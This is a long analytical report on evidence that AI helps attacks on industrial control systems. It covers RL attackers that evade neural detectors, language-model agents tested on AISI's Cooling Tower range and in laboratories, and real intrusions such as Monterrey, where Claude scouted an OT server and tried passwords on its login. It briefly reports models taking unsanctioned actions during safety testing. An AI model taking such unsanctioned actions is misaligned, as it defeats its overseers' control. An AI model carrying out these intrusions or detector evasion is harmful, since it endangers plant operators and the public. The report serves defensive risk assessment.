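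The target was a simulated building rather than an industrial plant. Each of the three attackers had to work through the building's computers to reach a temperature sensor, then falsify its readings so that the heating and cooling made people uncomfortable. Two of the attackers used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves over many trials by receiving rewards for good results. Only one of these two had the equations for the building's temperature. The third was greedy, meaning it always took the action with the largest immediate reward.

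After 50,000 practice runs, the learned attacker with the equations needed an average of 8.4 steps to reach the sensor, the one without them needed 8.7, and the greedy attacker needed 10.7. The gap between the two learned attackers was small, perhaps because the building had only one room and its temperature followed a single formula. The learned attackers made fewer and smaller changes late in each run, when their chances of success were falling, while the greedy one took larger risks.

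A saving of about a fifth is modest, and the greedy attacker was a fairly easy opponent. Bhattacharya and colleagues rewarded every successful break-in along the way, so the greedy attacker collected those rewards before moving on to the sensor. A script that took the shortest route would have been a harder test. All three attackers also worked from a map of the possible break-ins, and the simulated defender never reacted to them. An intruder in a real building could not practise 50,000 times without a good simulation of it.

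*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026) trains a defender, rather than an attacker, to decide when to reset parts of a plant's network. The defender faces three attackers with set strategies. One heads straight for the process, another explores first, and the third adapts only by following a hand-written rule to avoid components that the defender has just reset.

### An attacker that only delays messages

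*Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, January 2026) reports the most ambitious of these experiments. Its testbed uses commercial industrial controllers and network equipment to mix liquids from two reservoirs in a main tank. The attacker sits between a PLC and its equipment and slightly delays some of the messages, without falsifying any readings, so that valves open and close at the wrong moments. This is meant to wear out the valves and spoil the mixture over time without alerting detectors based on neural networks. One model trained by reinforcement learning chooses when to interfere, and a second, trained the same way, chooses which messages to delay.

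The attacker trained in a simulation, and the team then tested it on the physical testbed. This is closer to the rehearsal that Cary and Cebul had in mind than the 2019 experiment was. The team tried five detectors, which differed in the design of their neural networks. When an attacker simply delayed messages at random, the detectors flagged between 84 and 99 per cent of the attack. Against the stealthier version of the trained attacker, the result depended on what the attacker knew about them:

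| Attacker's knowledge of the detectors | Share of the attack flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 69 to 70 per cent |
| Partial: the general types of detector in use, and normal data from a similar process | 28 to 37 per cent |
| Complete | 0.1 per cent or less |

The first row is worse for the defender than it looks, because about half of what the detectors flagged in that test was normal activity. In the last row, the attacker has a copy of the detector and can practise against it. Keeping the detector's details secret therefore gives a plant real protection, though not enough to rely on.

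Pasikhani and colleagues also compared their trained attacker with simpler ones that did no learning, a comparison that many attack studies omit. Random delays cut the testbed's output by 1.9 per cent, and the detectors flagged 47 per cent of the activity on average. The stealthy trained attacker cut output by 4.1 per cent, and the detectors flagged 18 per cent of its activity. A simple attacker that wore out the equipment as fast as it could cut output by 7.8 per cent, but the detectors flagged 58 per cent. An aggressive version of the trained attacker cut output by more, 9.8 per cent, and the detectors flagged less of its activity, 36 per cent.

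These results are the best evidence in any of the experiments that training gives an attacker an advantage over a simple rule, mostly in stealth. The exact figures are less reliable. The detectors flagged at least 84 per cent of random delays in one test and 47 per cent in another, so a detection rate from this study is a poor guide to other settings.

Training the detectors on examples of the attack helped only partly. A combination of three detectors flagged 33 per cent of attacks at first, and the best set of improvements raised this to 52 per cent. The team did not test checks based on fixed rules, which had defeated the software in the 2019 water experiment. The team suggests adding simple limits to the PLC, for example on how far equipment may lag behind a command. Such limits would be cheap and might work well against an attack that consists entirely of delays.

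The method is also better suited to processes such as blending, dosing and filtering, which tolerate small variations in timing that can hide the delays. Pasikhani and colleagues expect fast-moving machinery and safety equipment to be harder targets, because a delay of even a few milliseconds may break a rule or attract attention.

### Few tests on manufacturing lines

Experiments with trained attack models have concentrated on water, energy and buildings, and few involve a manufacturing line. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite *GAN-Sec*, a 2019 study of production systems, as an example of using generative adversarial networks to build better detectors. In the clearest test of an attack, Pasikhani and colleagues tried their message-delaying attacker on three simulated factory scenes. One holds and separates boxes on a conveyor, another machines lids and bases, and the third assembles them.

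The stealthy attacker reduced output by about 3 to 5 per cent and raised the share of defective products by up to one percentage point. The detectors flagged 12 to 30 per cent of its activity. The aggressive version reduced output by 7 to 11 per cent, and the detectors flagged 34 to 55 per cent of its activity.

The team did not retrain the attacker for these scenes, so this is some evidence that a trained attack model can work outside the process it learned from. But people still had to specify which signals it should watch and which it could delay in each scene, and that requires some process comprehension. The scenes were also simplified layouts in commercial software, with no supervisors, quality inspectors or maintenance staff. In a real factory, staff who count products every hour might notice a 4 per cent drop in output even if the detector never raised an alarm.

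### Access, protections and transfer

In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the operating records, the position on the network, or both, so the experiments can't test the prediction that machine learning will shorten preparation. They also can't show whether weak attackers will benefit, because specialists built and ran all the attack models.

The experiments mostly lack mechanical protections. The treatment testbed lacked them, as Cary and Cebul noted, and the simulated building consisted of a few equations. An unsafe state in the 2019 experiment means only that a reading left its permitted range, which need not lead to damage in a plant with such protections. But a pressure relief valve does not prevent slow wear on another valve that opens and closes too often. Attacks like the one in *Baiting AI* may therefore lose less of their effect in a well-protected plant, although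 the harm they do is also smaller and slower.

There is little evidence that a model trained to attack one plant would work on another. Chen and colleagues reused their method on the second water plant, but they had to train a new model on that plant's records, and they warned that their results might not hold for full-size plants. This is hard to check because city waterworks keep their designs confidential. The same trained attacker did work across all three factory scenes, but only in simulation. None of these experiments used a model trained on one physical plant to attack another.

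## Tests of language-model agents on simulated plants and real equipment

Language-model agents need no training on a particular plant, and in 2026 three organisations tested how far they could get on industrial systems without it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a simulated control system. The American consulting firm Booz Allen used a laboratory with moving equipment, and the security company Forescout used one real PLC. All three spared the agents some of the work an intruder would have to do.

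### Cooling Tower

AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising and measuring attacks and defences. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's office network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and the best attempt completed three, but they were the first models to complete any of its steps reliably.

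Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to take over the office network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It could not finish Cooling Tower, but according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure did not necessarily mean that it was bad at attacking OT. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not finish Cooling Tower either, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

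AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. In May this version completed Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in 3 of 10 attempts and the office range in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The previously unsolved industrial range was thus solved within about a month, without the release of a new model.

It is less clear which skills had improved. If the April version failed on IT, the May version may have succeeded mainly because it was better at IT. The number of completed attempts does not distinguish skill with office computers, which is used in the espionage stage of an attack, from skill with industrial equipment, which the second stage requires.

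AISI's agents worked without human help once a run had begun, but the range gave them several advantages:

- They started with access to the network and an explicit instruction to attack it.
- Experts had arranged the range's weaknesses into a chain, so a route to the goal always existed. An intruder in a real plant has no such assurance.
- Nobody was defending the network, and it had no defensive software.
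- Setting off an alarm cost the agent nothing, so it could make as many noisy mistakes as its budget allowed.

Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads or writes. In AISI's comparison of the seven models, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, and the researchers saw no sign that the gains were levelling off. Raising the limit takes no technical skill, so an attacker can buy part of the improvement. This is some evidence against Cary and Cebul's expectation that only strong attackers would gain.

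Running these agents is cheap. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of the four models on the office range, while GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5.

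Overall, AISI found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its July results include no separate figure for Cooling Tower, though AISI said the pattern on its other ranges was broadly consistent with that on the office network. If the same delay applied to the May result, an open-weight model would complete Cooling Tower between September and December 2026. AISI cautioned against such projections because it could not tell from its measurements whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview had made.

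The May result probably understates what the best agents could do by the end of the year. AISI also tests models on shorter, self-contained hacking tasks, which it rates by how long they would take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, and succeeded so often on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limits well. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the set does not test knowledge of industrial processes, so it is weak evidence of how quickly agents are improving at the second stage.

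### What three successes in ten can show

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a confidence interval, and the Wilson interval is a version that works reasonably well for small samples. For an observed success rate r in n attempts, its two ends are

[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With r = 0.3 and n = 10, the midpoint is about 0.36 and the ends lie about 0.25 on either side of it. The interval therefore runs from about 11 to 60 per cent. The newer Mythos Preview might complete Cooling Tower in one attempt out of nine, or in three out of five.

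The same calculation for 6 successes in 10 on the office range gives 31 to 83 per cent. The two intervals overlap too much to show which range was harder for this version of the model. If AISI had seen 30 successes in 100 attempts on Cooling Tower, the interval would have narrowed to 22 to 40 per cent. At $85 a run, 100 attempts would cost $8,500, although a more advanced model than Opus 4.6 might cost more.

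More attempts would reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. Cooling Tower is one simulated system with a known route through it, so even if the success rate there were known exactly, the rate at a working power station could be far lower.

### Booz Allen's laboratory

Booz Allen's test, reported in October 2026, resembled a plant more closely in one respect, because its agents moved physical equipment. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reported that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated OT laboratory, working on unfamiliar systems and adapting when something blocked them. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, includes the manipulation of equipment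 in the same 16 minutes, so the time to a physical effect is less certain than the time to reach the control network.

The isolation was a sensible precaution, because AISI alone had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by two models in July, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Sixteen minutes is very fast compared with past attacks. The Kyiv intruders took about two months, and perhaps much longer, to get from the office network to the control network. Part of the difference is that a real company's network is larger than a laboratory's, and people who want to stay hidden often work slowly on purpose. But the speed would be a problem for defenders even if a real network took an agent ten times as long, or 160 minutes. Asahi, for example, needed four hours to isolate its data centre after noticing the attack.

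The finding that agents coped with unfamiliar systems is more relevant to the predictions made in 2020 than their speed is. Cary and Cebul saw each plant's unique layout as a barrier, but that barrier is weaker if an agent can study a new plant during the attack.

How much it weakens depends on what the agents had to understand. In the town waterworks, an agent needs only access and a working command to start the pump. To make the tank overflow, it would also have to understand the process well enough to deal with the tank's separate protections and keep the operator from noticing. A test in which an agent moves machinery can therefore leave process comprehension, the harder half of the problem, unexamined.

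The total of eight scenarios is also not a success rate. If each scenario had been a single attempt at an equally difficult task, eight successes out of eight would give a Wilson interval of 68 to 100 per cent for the success rate. The evidence would be stronger if every scenario had been run repeatedly, and weaker if staff had helped during the runs.

Booz Allen's methods in an earlier test offer some guidance on interpreting the result. For *The Offensive Frontier*, published in August 2026, the firm had 18 models attack an office network and scored them from the network's own logs and sensors rather than the models' accounts. This is good practice because an agent may wrongly report success.

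The August test also showed how much the surrounding software can matter. Booz Allen gave each model control of a computer and no other help, and most did not take over the network. But Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, rivalled Claude Mythos when the firm connected it to an attack harness, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and feedback. A result credited to "AI models" may therefore be due in good part to the engineers who built the harness. Specialists can write a harness once and share it, which resembles the packaged expertise that Sá and colleagues expected.

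In another finding from August, American and Chinese models alike scored close to the maximum at finding a flaw that Booz Allen had planted in a small program. When the flaw was a real, previously unknown one in a large piece of working software, only Anthropic's most advanced models found it, and only one of them understood it well enough to exploit it. The designers of any artificial network also have to choose its weaknesses, which may be easier to find than those in a real plant. However, plants leave known weaknesses open for years, so an intruder may not need to discover a new one.

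Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these results. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises security services for industrial companies and more than 500 completed assessments. ExecutiveBiz reported that the firm's August report called for enforceable deadlines for critical infrastructure operators to show they are ready for AI-enabled attacks, and that the firm launched a product designed to mislead attacking AI agents alongside the report. This commercial interest doesn't make the October result wrong, but it is a reason to want the work repeated by an organization that sells nothing to plant owners.

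### Forescout's controller

Forescout reported a much less fluent performance in September 2026. Its researchers tested whether Claude could adapt a working attack from their earlier research on one model of PLC to a similar model from the same maker. The differences between the two models made the task difficult, although Cybersecurity Dive described the second device as the same model.

The agent started with the existing attack, a copy of the second PLC's firmware, and a physical PLC for testing. It did not have the firmware's source code and could not observe the device's internal state while it ran. The target was a single controller, and the agent did not have to cross a company network first or understand a physical process afterwards.

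The agent needed human help. In one session it misread the PLC's software and produced an attack that did not work, and in others it reached the limit on how much text the model could handle before it found the cause of the problem. The researchers steered it away from dead ends, corrected its mistakes and supplied technical context. They also replaced the first model with a more capable one, Claude Opus 4.6. The agent eventually got its own code to run on the PLC, which the researchers confirmed by having the device send harmless messages.

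The final stage of this work took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage fees. That is about six times what AISI paid for a complete run on a cyber range with the same model, and it excludes the earlier stages, the researchers' time and the hardware. Forescout conceded that, for now, the same researcher could have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI.

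Most of the effort went into one obstacle specific to that device. After the agent and the researchers overcame it, the agent produced two working demonstrations in just 12 minutes. Forescout reasonably concluded that if models get better at overcoming such obstacles, the rest of the work will be easy to automate. An agent that needed no help could adapt attacks to many kinds of device at once, while a human expert can adapt an attack to only one device at a time.

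The researchers then asked the agent to extend the attack so they could control the PLC remotely. While trying, the agent made an error that permanently destroyed the device. Better equipment for observing the PLC would probably have helped the agent diagnose its failures, but an intruder in a plant would not have that equipment either.

Destroying the PLC might satisfy an attacker who wanted to cause any disruption at all, because the town would have to run its pump by hand until a replacement arrived. But an attacker who planned to falsify the water-depth readings for weeks would have lost the access and secrecy the plan needed. Failed attempts had already crashed the PLC several times, and in a working plant each crash might have brought an engineer to look at it. An attacker could avoid the problem by buying the same PLC and practising on it at home, as Forescout in effect did.

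Forescout's experiment concerned breaking into a device, which Green and colleagues had considered the easier part of an attack. Forescout's earlier research had gone further, using the original attack in a scenario where an intruder overrode a movable bridge's safety system. Forescout reported that this took substantial expertise. Attackers also often do not need to break into a controller, because many controllers accept ordinary engineering instructions from anyone who can send them.

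Agents available in September 2026 may have been able to do more than this result shows. Opus 4.6 dates from February, and in AISI's tests on the office range it completed an average of 16 steps out of 32, against 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. A newer model might have needed less help. Forescout sells security products, and its report recommends the company's own framework for automated defence, so it had some incentive to stress the danger. But it also published the cost, the help the agent received and the destroyed device, all of which make the agent look less capable.

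The agents in the Forescout and Booz Allen tests faced different problems, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Finding a way through a network resembles the office work on which agents have improved fastest, and an agent can usually recover from a failed command there. An agent adapting code to a particular PLC gets little feedback, and some mistakes are irreversible. If a plant's controllers accept ordinary instructions, as many do, an attack may require only the ability to get through the network.

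### Defenders and decoys

Neither AISI's range nor Forescout's single PLC had anyone trying to stop the agent. The best evidence on how agents perform when someone does try to stop them comes from office networks. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six AI systems on 15 web applications and eight simulated company networks containing 156 computers in total. Some of the networks had security software or decoys, which are false targets used only to expose intruders. The design also allows for an operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour.

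The best system, based on GPT-5.5, solved 31.7 per cent of the tasks that began inside a network and 16.1 per cent of those that involved finding and exploiting flaws in web applications. When the researchers gave it more concrete hints about the targets, these figures rose to 46.3 and 33.0 per cent. Information about the target had also been very useful to the human attackers in earlier cases.

Liu and colleagues found that the agents made mistakes an alert defender could use, such as setting off decoys and leaving signs that would have warned of the attack. The agents also produced different results when they repeated the same task, and they could alter their attacks to get past security software. The overall success rates cover networks with and without defences, so they do not measure how much the defences reduced the agents' chances.

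Later models may still make such mistakes. In September 2026, the AI security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate rose from 94 to 100 per cent in simulated network attacks, from 85 to 100 per cent in finding and exploiting software flaws, and from 51 to 52 per cent in evading detection. Irregular judged that the new model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. The results suggest that an agent can become better at breaking in without becoming better at evading detection, although the tests were not industrial and a single comparison cannot establish a trend.

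### Repeated attempts when failure can end the campaign

An attacker who fails can try again, unless the failed attempt has led to discovery. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt ends the campaign with probability d because the defenders notice it and shut the attacker out. Let S be the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds. The attacker either succeeds at once, with probability p, or fails, goes undiscovered, and is then back at the start with the same chance S as before:

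S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives

S = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

The table's middle column uses the success rate from Cooling Tower, and the outer columns use the ends of its Wilson interval. The values of d are invented because AISI's range had no defenders. The formula also assumes that the attacker can make unlimited attempts and that each is independent of the others.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign (d) | Eventual success if p = 0.11 | Eventual success if p = 0.3 | Eventual success if p = 0.6 |
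|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 81% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 46% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 32% | 63% |

In the first row, nobody ever stops the attacker, so an agent with a 30 per cent success rate is almost certain to succeed eventually. Five attempts would give it an 83 per cent chance of at least one success, and ten would give it a 97 per cent chance. At $85 each, ten attempts would cost $850. Such an agent is therefore a serious threat to a plant that does not monitor its network.

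Discovery considerably lowers the attacker's chance of eventual success. At p = 0.3, that chance falls to 46 per cent if half of all failures end the campaign, and to 32 per cent if nine in ten do. It cannot fall below 30 per cent, however good the defenders are at noticing failures, because the attacker always gets a first attempt. To lower it further, defenders have to interrupt attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, or make each attempt less likely to succeed.

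Noticing failures also becomes less useful as agents improve, because there are fewer failures to notice. If each attempt had a 90 per cent chance of success (p = 0.9), an attacker would eventually succeed 91 per cent of the time, even if nine in ten failures ended the campaign. In Irregular's comparison, agents got better at breaking in but no better at hiding. If that pattern is typical, defenders would do better to look for signs of an intruder throughout an attack than to wait for a failed step.

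The most doubtful assumption in the calculation is that attempts are independent. An agent that kept notes on its failures could do better on later attempts than on the first. Repeated attempts could also help much less than the table suggests. Suppose that 30 plants in every 100 have a weakness that an agent can always exploit, and that it can find none in the other 70. Its first attempt on a randomly chosen plant would succeed 30 per cent of the time, as in the middle column. But if that attempt failed, every later attempt on the same plant would fail too, so the chance of eventual success would stay at 30 per cent even with no defenders. Ten attempts on one range cannot show which of these patterns is closer to the truth, but testing the same agent several times on each of many different plants could.

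## What observed intrusions show

Researchers can run an agent through a cyber range ten times, whereas a real intrusion happens once and leaves only the evidence the attacker failed to remove. Intrusions are still useful evidence because they happen on real networks, where nobody has arranged a route for the attacker to find.

Reports of these intrusions often merge three claims: that AI speeds up attackers' familiar work, that it lets people use skills they lack, and that it makes new physical effects possible. Evidence for one need not support the others. At the town waterworks, faster work would mean that a skilled intruder reached the pump's PLC in a day instead of a month. Wider access to skill would mean that a thief of customer records who had never heard of a PLC reached it too. A new physical effect would be damage to the pump or tank that no human team could have planned.

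### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of official data and civilian records. In late February, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign. One of the victims was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. According to SecurityWeek, Gambit brought in Dragos to evaluate the threat to the utility's industrial controls.

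Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyses more than 350 artefacts, most of them attack scripts written by AI models. The attacker used commercial models. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and revised the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and wrote up the results in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote grew to 17,000 lines and 49 modules, all built on publicly known techniques. A second program, for controlling the computers the attacker had taken over, went from basic to professional in two days.

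The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and asked Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server running a platform that passes data between the industrial equipment and the office network and lets staff monitor and control the equipment. Nobody had told Claude to look for such a server or given it any background on industrial systems, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker had previously meant to attack OT. Claude nevertheless judged the server an important target, researched the product and tried many likely passwords on its login page, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker entered the OT network, so the intrusion had no known physical effect.

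The intrusion is good evidence that AI can speed up an attacker's work. Dragos judged that Claude compressed days or weeks of programming into hours, and that it recognised the industrial server within hours of reaching the office network, which would have taken a person considerably longer. These are experienced investigators' estimates rather than measurements, because there is no intrusion without AI at the same utility to compare with this one.

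The evidence that AI widens access to skill is more limited. Dragos summed up the case on its download page: "The adversary had no meaningful OT knowledge. The AI provided it." The AI explained what the platform did and why it mattered, which the attacker could have learned by looking up the product's name. But someone hunting for personal records might never have thought to look it up. Dragos argues that far more attackers know IT than OT, and that a model that points out industrial assets could lead many of them to target plants. The argument is persuasive even though this attempt failed.

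Everything Claude did at the utility belongs to the espionage stage of an attack. If one of the passwords had worked, the attacker would still have had to learn which pump served which district and what would happen if it stopped. Dragos concluded that the models of the time added no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, and that it had not seen AI disrupt infrastructure on its own in any real attack. A utility that watches its internal traffic also has a good chance of noticing someone trying passwords in bulk.

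The Monterrey intrusion comes closer than any other public case to contradicting Cary and Cebul's prediction that only strong attackers would gain. The attacker, who apparently knew nothing about industrial systems, reached the login page of one but was still far from causing a planned physical effect.

### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned of attackers using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States (NSA, 2026).

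NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) contains both observations and judgements about what they mean. The agencies reported as fact that the attackers used internet scanning services to find exposed controllers and had AI write scripts from public information about known weaknesses. The scripts were disguised as ordinary monitoring software. The attackers got in because some devices still had factory passwords or very weak ones, and they both read from and wrote to controllers' memory. Some of the targeted controller models were built for safety systems.

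The agencies judged it "likely" that the attackers were conducting long-term reconnaissance, refining their techniques on particular models of PLC and preparing to disrupt plants later. The advisory lists what unauthorised access could lead to, from spoiled products to injuries, but it reports no stopped plants or damaged machines and gives no number of victims. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, likewise summarised the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks.

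Writing to a controller is more serious than trying passwords on a login page. If a script changes a water tank's set point, the pump will respond whether or not the attacker understands why. The agencies suggested several possible reasons for the writes to controllers, including testing what the scripts could do and preparing for a later attack.

The agencies listed critical manufacturing among the six most targeted sectors, along with energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. They did not rank the six or say how many sites were involved. Unlike the attacks on Asahi and JLR, this is direct evidence that attackers are interested in the controllers on factory floors. The agencies also mentioned theft of process recipes as a possible result, which would be more useful to a competitor than to a saboteur.

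The advisory states that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write working attack scripts for industrial systems. The published findings support the claim about time better than the claim about expertise. If AI wrote the scripts, it probably saved time. Whether it also replaced expertise depends on who the attackers were, because a state's engineers could have written similar scripts themselves. Greig (2026) reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that the agencies did not name the attackers. Several of the agencies referred questions to the White House and the NSA, neither of which had replied by publication. No public attribution appears to have followed by early December.

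Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests the security of industrial systems, told Greig that the barrier "used to be expertise" and is now time. He also called the activity the first half of an attack and said that the second half takes little effort once the first is done. He is probably right about crude disruption, but an attacker would still need to understand the industrial process to cause a planned effect.

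### The Iran-linked campaign

An older campaign shows how much attackers can do to exposed controllers with ordinary software. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes attacks since at least March on government facilities, waterworks and energy companies. Seven agencies published it on 7 April and expanded it on 22 July. They attributed the attacks to an Iran-affiliated group and thought the attacks had escalated in response to the war with the United States and Israel.

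The attackers rented servers abroad and used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to PLCs left open to the internet. They copied the project files, which contain the program a PLC runs, then altered or deleted parts of that program and falsified what operators saw on their screens. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning. A few victims had their operations disrupted and lost money.

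In one case, the attackers loaded an altered PLC program that still performed the functions downstream equipment depended on but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. This took more than access, because someone had to understand the original program well enough to tell those parts apart. Much of the necessary information came from the PLC, since anyone who can download its program can read what it does. One PLC's program does not describe a whole plant, but it may contain enough information for an attacker to endanger the equipment that PLC controls.

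In Cary and Cebul's terms, this was direct manipulation combined with false information for the operators. It went further into the second stage of an attack than anything in the Monterrey case or the August advisory. The methods the FBI and its partners described do not require AI.

The intrusions did take preparation. The agencies linked the campaign to earlier activity by CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which compromised at least 75 devices in a campaign that began in November 2023. That year the group was also defacing controller screens with political messages. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces the group's later work against exposed industrial systems. According to IntelFusions' summary of that research, *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned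 servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the group spent 18 months building up and rotating more than 65 rented servers loaded with commercial engineering software. The group needed no custom malware, and people carried out the interference by hand.

These 18 months are not comparable with the roughly seven months in Cary and Cebul's longest case. The group was assembling servers it could use against many victims, whereas an intruder inside one network is studying one plant. AI could shorten either kind of preparation, but a reduction in one would be little evidence of a reduction in the other.

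The campaign is not a clean example of an attack without AI either. Compare the Cloud's *Iran-Linked Hackers Target US Water Systems Across 12 States* mentions that researchers have documented the group using ChatGPT for research and debugging code. This might have saved the attackers some time, but it would be hard to show that they needed it, because their main tools were commercial programs that engineers use every day.

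### Flooding and lost pressure at American waterworks

The clearest physical effects of 2026 came from a wave of attacks on American water utilities. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), issued jointly with the EPA on 30 July, said that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. The attackers reached controllers over the internet and changed settings, including passwords, so staff could no longer monitor the equipment or, in some cases, control it. Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes.

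An attacker can cause this kind of damage without process comprehension. If someone locks staff out of the town's PLC while the pump is running, and the change also stops the PLC from switching the pump off, the tank will overflow even if the attacker doesn't know there is a tank. Green and colleagues expected attackers who don't study a process to cause easily noticed disruption like this, but such disruption can still include a flooded pumping station. The severity at each site depended on what the PLC controlled and whether staff could run the equipment by hand.

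The FBI also noticed that outside contractors had set up similar networks for several victims, which may have let the attackers repeat one success at many sites. The differences between plants that Cary and Cebul saw as a barrier matter much less when attackers only want to lock people out of a common type of controller.

The first reported attacks were in Minnesota, where they affected dozens of municipalities. By early August, utilities in at least 12 states had reported attacks, according to The Record's *Cyberattacks on water systems expand to 12 states*. CISA later counted more than 100 water systems targeted in July but knew of no significant disruption to water service, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. That can still be consistent with flooding and lost pressure if the damage was local and brief, or if many of the targeted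 systems kept the attackers out. In New Jersey, staff at two affected utilities switched to manual operation and customers never lost their supply, a state official told Cybersecurity Dive.

The true number may be higher. OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reported that a Dragos representative mentioned victims outside the water sector and that an anonymous state official was worried about transport and energy.

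Responsibility for the attacks is less certain than much of the coverage suggested. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* said officials suspected a link to Iran-backed hackers. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* repeated a report that a single Iranian state group was most likely responsible, but noted that CISA's account did not name an attacker. In early August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that intelligence agencies had not definitively concluded that Iran was behind the attacks in Minnesota.

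The FBI and EPA did not attribute any part of these attacks to AI. Weak or missing passwords and a direct connection to the internet were enough to let the attackers in. At utilities with these weaknesses, AI may add little to what one attacker can do to one controller, but it could increase how many people try, or how many controllers each can attack in a day.

### Malware full of invented details

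Around the time of the Monterrey investigation, security companies were also examining ZionSiphon, malware meant to disrupt Israeli desalination plants, partly by tampering with chlorine levels. Darktrace published an analysis in April 2026. Dragos replied in *ZionSiphon* that the program was a poor attempt to produce industrial malware with a language model, did not work, and posed no credible threat to any plant.

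CyberScoop reported that Darktrace itself had noticed the sample did not seem to work, because of an error in the code that checks which country it is in. Dragos argued that fixing this error would not make the malware work. To check whether it had reached a desalination plant, the malware looked for certain programs and files, but their names were made up. The settings files it was written to alter did not exist either, and its way of communicating with industrial equipment was unrealistic. *ZionSiphon*, published by another industrial security company, Nozomi Networks, also cites the made-up file locations as a sign that a language model had written the code.

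If that inference is right, the ZionSiphon case counts against the claim that AI gives unskilled people industrial skills. Whoever wrote the malware apparently knew little about desalination, and the model filled the gaps with guesses. In Monterrey, Claude was working inside a real network, where it could read documentation and correct its mistakes. ZionSiphon's developer seems to have had no such feedback. Dragos estimated that making the malware work would take months of research into the process and the particular victim, and probably a break-in to collect the information.

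Dragos examined the sample in March, so it is weak evidence of what the models available at the end of the year could do. A newer model would make fewer programming errors. But the layout of a particular plant's computers is often not public, and a model that has never had access to them can only guess at it, however well it writes code.

### What case reports leave out

ZionSiphon also illustrates a bias in how investigators recognise AI-written code. They attributed it to AI because of its mistakes, and competent code contains fewer of them. A skilled attacker who checks a model's work and removes the oddities may produce code that looks human-written. The attacks that investigators attribute to AI could therefore be less competent, on average, than AI-assisted attacks as a whole. Investigators could also mistake human code for AI code, because people invent file names and copy code they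 don't understand too.

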